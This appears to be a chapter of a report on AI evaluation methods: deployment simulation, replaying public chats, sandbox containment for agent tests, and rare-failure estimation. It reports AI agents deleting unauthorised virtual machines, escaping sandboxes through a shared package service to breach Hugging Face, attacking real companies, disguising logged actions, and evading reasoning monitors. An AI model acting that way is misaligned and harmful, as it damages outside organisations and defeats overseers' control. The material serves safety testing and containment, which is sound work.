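OpenAI has used deployment simulation for each major model since, but has had mixed success in checking its forecasts against real use. When it forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour in April 2026, it warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July it had changed the software so much that it could no longer fairly compare GPT-5.5's real rates with that forecast. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and promises to make such checks possible in future. The forecasts are still useful before a release, but without the check, outsiders have to trust that they are accurate.

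The simulation itself had improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own ChatGPT conversations, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misconduct. Chance could explain most of the harmful content errors, but it could not explain several of the misconduct errors.

OpenAI also now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates, so that any bias the two simulations share cancels out. This method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and didn't adjust for the number of categories. With that threshold, 20 categories in which nothing had changed could produce about two false alarms, so a single flagged category is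 a reason to look more closely.

The simulation's most useful forecast was that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside the company, would more often take severity-3 actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes. An agent asked to delete the "old" folder on a shared drive could make the same mistake if it couldn't find that folder.

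The forecast for the next model was more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each finished the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged severity-3 behaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 30% to 69%. The size of the improvement is uncertain even with 54,000 tasks because both rates are very low, at 0.135% and 0.063%.

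GPT-6 Astra may not really be that much better behaved, because it may have suspected that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When the company excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer severity-3 flags, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the fall, though unvoiced suspicion might.

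OpenAI gives more weight to the win rate, 42.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, because several models produced the original sessions. But GPT-6 Astra, unlike the judge, had no real ending to compare with the simulated one. Its much higher rate of suspicion shows that replaying real work doesn't always keep a newer model from suspecting a test, even though it seemed to with GPT-5.2.

The other reason is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Deleting files without permission is visible in the model's actions, but deliberately doing poor work or hiding uncertainty may not be. The problem has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed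 more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can replay conversations from WildChat instead of private records. The dataset contains a million conversations that volunteers agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replay 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from the replays had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better behaved of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

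An average error of 2.44 is surprisingly small for conversations that are two or three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common behaviour from a very rare one, but not to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 10,000".

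Replaying WildChat could also reveal habits that no model had when people wrote the messages. GPT-5.1 did its calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as it did with real users. The habit comes from the new model, so an old request for a sum is enough to trigger it.

For six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work was done, the collection's errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An evaluator will learn little from such conversations about how an agent will handle a shared drive.

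Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depends on the behaviour, though. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty became about three times larger, presumably because it's hard to tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

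Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies, which no single company's private records allow. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. At 1.5 cents a reply, the replies cost about $150 per model before grading.

Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri. Although Petri invents elaborate high-stakes scenarios and most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, the two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs. A model that behaves well in everyday conversation may also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that ordinary faults, such as excessive compliance or made-up facts, strongly influence Petri's average scores. If so, the agreement is little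 evidence about how the models compare on sabotage or deception. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, but replacing it with the company's older o3 model hardly changed the ranking.

### What a replay leaves out

The conversations a developer may replay aren't a random sample of how people use its model. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, software that connects to the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and agents often work with files, so the model could misbehave at quite different rates in the missing conversations.

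Removing personal details to protect privacy can also distort the recorded conversations. GPT-5.5's forecast showed a rise in fabricated facts, and OpenAI suspected that its software for removing these details caused some of the rise. This may be because a reply that mentions an earlier detail looks invented once the software has deleted that detail.

A replay normally covers one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges didn't noticeably improve the estimates. That result may not apply to failures that build up slowly, such as a model gradually encouraging someone to depend on it. The older model wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so the candidate can only continue a relationship it didn't create. For coding agents, the "reply" includes all the tool calls up to the user's next message, so the method covers long stretches of work, but it doesn't show how people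 would respond to that work.

The forecasts also depend on the graders' accuracy. The fifth step uses the same graders before and after release, so a small forecast error shows only that the two measurements agree, and both could be wrong. If a behaviour occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags 1 innocent reply in 10,000, it would report about 15 cases per 100,000 both times. The forecast would look perfect although two-thirds of the cases were false alarms. A developer can estimate the share of false alarms by having people read a sample of the flagged replies, which is practical because there are few of them. Finding the cases that a grader misses is harder, since they are scattered among all the replies it passed.

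Old conversations also contain only requests that people thought an old model could handle. People didn't ask GPT-4 to spend a night reorganising a company's records, so replaying its conversations can't show how a model that can do the job would go about it. The strong results from replaying one GPT-5 model's conversations with the next may not carry over to a release with new capabilities.

Finally, a replay can't measure failures that are unlikely to appear in it. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million replies without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it is rarer than that. Generating them at 1.5 cents each would cost $450,000, before grading. Williams and colleagues suggest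 choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate for that choice, but they haven't yet built this into the method.

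## Keeping the simulation sealed off from the real world

OpenAI's tool simulator can look things up on live network services but can't change anything there. Testers who want more realism can connect the agent itself to the internet, so that it can install software, read documentation and visit working websites as it would in deployment. But this also lets a capable agent harm people outside the test.

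Realism also makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has strayed out of its sandbox, which it must do before it can stop itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that simulated networks often contain realistic details, so a realistic-looking target isn't clear evidence that the model has left the test.

Cybersecurity tests carry the most risk. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to find out the most a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests also favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. Several of these tests went wrong in the summer of 2026.

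### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they shared one internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents used it to leave messages for one another, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get out of their sandboxes.

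METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems.

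Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they obtained the text, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy.

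METR's figures are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The work used about $400,000 in model credits, roughly three times the budget for 3,000 runs on the simulated shared drive.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw them using a message board and reaching the internet. Staff traced a 27 June security alert to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run. The package service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report.

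The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate in hindsight. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions. A more realistic setup would therefore probably have been safer too, but it wouldn't have measured the models' full ability.

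### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of a hundred runs would almost certainly have included no break-ins. Anthropic later found a seventh run that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

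The seven runs made up four incidents, each with a different Claude model. All four involved hacking exercises from the same outside company, Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, attacked it and downloaded user data.
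- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target after 24 hours, when the test environment shut the target down automatically. It looked for the target elsewhere and broke into another organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside system.

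Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI had paused a different unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios reports that Meta's models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

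### What happens when a model is told that nothing is real

A model that believes it has no internet access can easily conclude that the testers must have built anything that looks like the internet. Mythos 5 reasoned this way for most of its run. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise that the evidence was real, but the context led it to a different conclusion.

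Stronger evidence that the target was real changed the model's reasoning more than its actions. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and made the tool results look more obviously real. The share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

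Telling the model what was allowed worked better than giving it evidence that the target was real. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays it acted against the company 69% of the time, and adding a record showing that the business was years old lowered the rate only to 67%. A notice that access wasn't permitted lowered it to 23%, and in most of those cases the model read things without changing them. A direct note from the operator lowered it to zero. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

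The false statement about internet access is probably only part of the explanation. The early Opus 4.6 had read a similar statement and attacked real systems because it assumed they belonged to the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. Training may also contribute. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. Anthropic suspects that this biases models towards the same conclusion when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake.

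### How much network to allow

With no network at all, an agent can still work with files, local software and a large simulated company, as in Zero Energy. But it can't download a missing package or follow a link, which makes some ordinary tasks impossible. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around this and tried to compromise the package service. Testers who cut the connection therefore need to check that each task is still possible, and should load the packages and documents it needs in advance. That would also remove the need for a shared package service. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that sandboxed agents didn't need access to such a service.

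An intercepted network, such as Google's Mirror Dimension, keeps real web addresses and working pages while a local program answers every request. The agent will notice the simulation if it visits a site nobody has built. If the program can't answer a request, it should refuse it, even though an error page looks less realistic. Forwarding the request to the real internet would be dangerous, because the agent would then be dealing with real systems while most of what it had seen was simulated. An agent may also misread technical clues. Mythos 5 didn't recognise the genuine certificates on its connections and took this as a sign that the internet was fake.

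Read-only web access gives agents real pages, including ones the tester didn't think of. It is hard to enforce because requesting a page also sends information to the site, and some sites act on what they receive. OpenAI's sandboxes could include a web cache for fetching content, and in May agents used it to publish files and a small application on Hugging Face. Live pages may also contain the answers to the test. A stored collection of pages avoids both problems, but it goes out of date and has gaps. OpenAI now allows its riskiest tests at most a cached service.

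Monitored live access is the most realistic option, but it relies on somebody stopping the agent in time. UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity test in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. Security staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

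Most tests of ordinary work don't need access to live systems. For example, an agent that tidies an architecture firm's shared drive can send its emails to a simulated mail server that never delivers them. The tester should still make sure that no real company has the firm's name. An obviously fake name would make the agent suspect a test, so it's better to invent a plausible one and register its web address to keep anyone else from owning it.

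### Matching the sandbox to the model

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes open-source add-ons for Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. The model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the result. An agent that takes control of the sandbox therefore doesn't automatically control the software running the test. The institute is considering how to respond if an agent tries to attack Inspect through the results sent back from the sandbox.

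The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose runs a few containers, which are packaged environments that share the host computer's operating system. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers and starts or stops them as needed. Proxmox runs virtual machines, which are harder to escape because they have their own operating systems. The institute recommends Proxmox for high-risk tests.

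An accompanying guide treats isolation as three separate decisions. Tooling isolation limits what the model can ask for, including whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents it from taking over the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls what it can contact. If the shared-drive agent can only list, move and delete invented files, a container with no network is probably enough. A model trying to break into a simulated company needs to be able to run almost any command, so it should have a virtual machine and no outside connection. Strong isolation of one kind doesn't make up for weak isolation of another, so even an excellent virtual machine doesn't protect outsiders if the model has internet access.

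UK AISI advises stronger isolation for more capable models and higher-stakes tests. But testers often run a test to find out how capable a model is, so they have to choose the sandbox before they know. They should assume that a new model is more capable than the last one. OpenAI uses existing models as capability thresholds. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in every training run or evaluation with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all use with tools if the model is in the class of GPT-6 Astra.

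### A containment checklist

Many of these checks come from the practices that Anthropic asks its testing partners to follow, and others from the failures in the 2026 incidents. Before a run, a tester should:

- List everything the sandbox can reach, then everything those systems can reach. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the package service did.
- Block all connections except the one to the model, and keep the access keys for it outside the sandbox.
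- Try to reach the internet from inside before every evaluation, since a later change can undo an earlier check.
- Have the target model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then try to escape while people watch. This should happen without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model's instructions should be to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Separate agents that aren't supposed to cooperate, with no shared storage or login details.
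- Confirm that every task has a solution and that its target will stay available for the whole run.
- Provide a way to give up, and test it. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a penalty-free exit, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target.
- State which systems the model may use. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" rather than the claim "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

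Clear limits needn't make a test less realistic, because clients normally give human security testers similar rules. But they change what the test measures. A test of whether a model respects a boundary without a reminder, as in Siren, must omit the reminder, so it needs a second secure sandbox around the one the model may escape.

During a run, the tester should:

- Monitor actions, network traffic and the model's reasoning, using a monitor that knows the task's limits.
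- Also run the monitor without the reasoning. When Anthropic's monitor could read Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. Without them it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the reasoning mentioned it, so both versions are necessary.
- Block a suspicious action before it happens, then end the run and alert a person.
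- Decide in advance who can stop a test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false.
- Keep logs where the agent can't change them. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

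### Whether any sandbox is secure enough

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes, earlier testing and monitoring all help but don't solve the underlying problem of building a sandbox that can hold something far more intelligent than the people who built it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training rather than just before release.

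OpenAI's approach is to use several independent protections, so that an agent has to defeat all of them to escape. If two protections each stop 99% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 would get past both. But METR says that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so at that rate a few would still get out. The agents also shared what they learned, so one success could help all the others. The failures may also be related. For example, the same false belief could lead a model to attack a real system and its monitor to ignore the attack.

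Having the target model try to escape is a useful check, but it can't show that the sandbox will hold a stronger model. Zero Energy kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but not its successors, and the same could happen with a sandbox, so testers need to repeat the check with each new model. The first attempt is the most dangerous because nobody knows what that model can do.

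## Finding rare failures with fewer simulated runs

The rarest failures may take more simulated runs to find than any budget covers. Developers of driverless cars faced this problem before developers of language models did. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, but using a fleet that size would amount to releasing the cars before knowing whether they are safe.

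The calculation uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years earlier.

Estimating a death rate takes far more driving than ruling out a high one. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. By February 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026), still less than 275 million. Each software change also weakens the case for counting earlier miles.

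### What plain sampling costs

Waymo also drives billions of miles in simulation, where nobody can get hurt. Simulated runs follow the same statistics as real ones, though. The simplest method, plain sampling, is to run situations as often as they occur in real use, count the failures and divide by the number of runs. If the true failure rate is p and there are N runs, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing this by p gives the relative error, e:

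e = √((1 − p) / (p × N))

Solving for N gives

N = (1 − p) / (p × e²)

For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, an estimate to within 10% takes about

1 / (0.000001 × 0.01) = 100 million runs

That would cost $184 million at $1.84 a run, and $10 million even at ten cents a run. The 10% is one standard error. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10%, the stricter standard that Kalra and Paddock used, would take almost four times as many runs.

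The 100 million runs would contain about 100 failures, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. A tester who could make failures more frequent by a known factor would reach 100 failures in fewer runs and get the same precision for much less money.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does this by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose every failure of the agent that tidies a shared drive happens when a folder marked "old" holds the only copy of something, and that such folders come up in one request in 1,000. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so within these situations it must be one in 1,000. The formula for plain sampling then gives

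0.999 / (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 100,000 runs

Suppose a model fails only on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 1,000 requests. A tester simulates only requests of that kind and sees about 100 failures in 100,000 runs, a rate of 0.1%. Multiplying that rate by 0.001 gives an overall failure rate of one in a million. At $1.84 a run, the test costs $184,000. Simulating all kinds of requests would take about 100 million runs to produce as many failures, at a cost of $184 million.

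The general version gives each run its own correction. If a situation x occurs with probability p(x) in real use, and the tester samples it with probability q(x), then

estimated rate = average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the run's weight. A situation that the tester samples 1,000 times too often gets a weight of one thousandth, so the estimate is right on average.

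The estimate is right only if the tester knows p(x). If folders of this kind actually come up in one request in 500, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the mistake.

Failures outside the chosen situations are a worse problem, because the tester never sees them. The agent might also delete things when two employees give it conflicting instructions, and no number of runs with "old" folders would show this. Using some runs for ordinary requests helps less than it seems to. If 10,000 ordinary requests produce no failures, the rest of real use could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate the tester set out to measure.

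### Background traffic that causes trouble

Driving is more complicated because danger depends on what other cars do from moment to moment. A simulator could make every nearby car more aggressive, but then each of their decisions would need a weight, and the journey's weight would be the product of those weights. Over hundreds of decisions, these products vary so widely that a few journeys dominate the estimate.

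*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find rare crashes with fewer simulated runs. The researchers' simulated cars learned from recordings of real traffic and drove normally almost all the time. But when a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in close ahead, could cause a crash, they made it more often than real drivers would. To train them, the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the data. The University of Michigan (2023), where the team worked, calls the problem of dangerous events being so rare the "curse of rarity".

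The researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while software surrounded it with simulated traffic. Their method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have, without biasing the result. That speed-up would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

The estimates are unbiased only if the recordings reflect how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the data suggests, the method will underestimate crashes from cutting in by half, and the rarest manoeuvres have the least data. The study also covered only moving objects and the shape of the road, not weather, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*.

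Later work has extended the method and applied the same idea to other uses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses adversarial behaviour to make driving systems more robust in rare situations. An adversary that only searches for crashes is useful for training, but without weights a tester can't use it to estimate how often the crashes would happen.

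### Roads and kitchens that a model generates

A simulator built from recorded traffic can't easily show a car anything missing from the recordings. Waymo's world model, introduced in February 2026, generates new scenes instead. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive 3D environments by training on a huge collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

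Engineers can change the car's movements in Waymo's model, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept going where it actually gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe a change in words. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive break down visually when the car strays too far from the original route, but Waymo says its model keeps the scene consistent. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

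Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. These are demonstrations, and the company gives no figures on how closely its cars' simulated behaviour matches their behaviour on real roads. Scenes like these also have no known probability, so if the car handles the elephant badly, engineers can fix the fault but can't weight the failure and add it to an estimate of the crash rate.

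Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares simulated with real results for robots. The simulator is based on Veo 2, a model that generates video, and was trained further on recordings of robots. Given an image of a scene and a planned series of movements, it generates what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policy, the model that controls the robot, uses these images to choose its next movements, and the simulator generates the images that follow. This continues for eight seconds, and then a person judges whether the robot completed its task.

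The researchers tested eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, and ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore rely on it to choose between two policies, though it would overestimate how often each one fails. A few real trials might be enough to correct the estimates, since the relationship between simulated and real success rates was close to a straight line.

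The simulator also predicted which changes to a scene would harm performance most. The researchers used an image-editing model to add soft toys, lay a coloured cloth behind the objects or swap in an unfamiliar object, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the toys did the least harm and the unfamiliar object did the most, both in simulation and in reality. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When the researchers told it to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

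Other edited scenes contained hazards. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it, the robot closed it without removing them. The real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour when the researchers recreated these scenes with props.

The simulator's own mistakes limit how rare a failure it can measure. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, and contact with small objects was generally hard to simulate. If such errors spoil one video in 100, a person would have to check every failed run to find a failure that the robot makes once in 10,000 attempts. The eight-second videos are also too short to show mistakes that build up over a longer task.

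### Rare replies to a single question

Chance affects both what a user writes to a language model and which of many possible replies the model produces. Most tests sample one reply to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it replied once to each, always choosing the most probable next word. Over 10,000 random replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions.

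Part of that rise could come from the judge wrongly flagging harmless replies. If it flagged one in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of the questions even if the model never gave one. But the judge found harmful replies for only 17.9% of the questions with another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate is probably much lower.

To avoid sampling 10,000 replies every time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an unsafe copy of the model. They found the pattern of activations that distinguishes harmful replies from safe ones and added it while the model was writing, which made harmful answers much more frequent. They then weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's probability. If the altered model writes a reply with probability 2% and the original with probability 0.002%, that reply counts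 as one thousandth of a failure.

An altered model that differs too much from the original gives unreliable weights, so the researchers kept the two close. They mixed the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at every word, and could switch back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

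For rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered copy instead of steering it. The training made the rare event more likely and penalised the copy for differing too much from the original. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million that depended on whether particular tokens appeared, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training.

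These estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each, 95% of the estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. The models were also small (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters) because checking the method requires repeating hundreds of estimates many times.

Yang and colleagues explain why these methods are harder to apply to text than to the engineering problems they were developed for. A small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens. The weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences accumulate. If the altered copy gives every token a probability 5% too high, the weight of a 200-token reply will be wrong by a factor of about 17,000 unless the calculation accounts for it exactly, and replies that drift by different amounts will have very different weights.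 Engineers can also often measure how close a system came to failing, for example by the gap between two cars. Whether an agent deleted important data is a yes-or-no fact, so the search has no measure of how close a run came to failure.

### Copying the runs that look dangerous

Splitting, another classical method, breaks one rare event into several more common ones. A one-in-a-million failure might require six steps towards danger, each happening one time in ten. The tester runs the simulation until some runs have taken the first step, continues from copies of those runs until some have taken the second, and so on, then multiplies the six rates together. In the ideal case, about 5,400 runs at each step, or roughly 32,000 in all, would give the same 10% precision as 100 million plain runs.

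*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to text. The model writes many replies at once, and at intervals a program groups the unfinished ones by how likely they look to turn harmful. It copies replies in the rare, higher-risk groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. All the text comes from the original model, so bad grouping makes the estimate of how often harmful replies occur noisier but doesn't bias it.

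On a small story-writing model, the gain was much smaller than in the ideal case. For an event that happened in about one in 80,000 stories, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping the unfinished stories by how toxic they already were did worse than plain sampling, because the first few words are a poor predictor of how a story will end. The model's internal activations were a better predictor early on. The average of 40 estimates was within a few percent of the true rate, but individual estimates, each from 14,336 stories, were typically off by more than the rate itself.

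The method has a clearer advantage when testers change their definition of failure. After sampling, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold to include milder stories and recalculated the failure rate from the same stories. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the best versions of the new method were within 2%. Safety teams often revise their definitions of harm, and testers who have steered hard towards the old definition may have to start again.

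The same approach could suit agents, but copying an unfinished agent run means copying its environment too, because two copies of the agent working on the same drive would interfere with each other. Testers could do this with working software that they can save and restore partway through a run. An environment that exists only in an auditor's messages is easy to copy, but it is prone to state drift.

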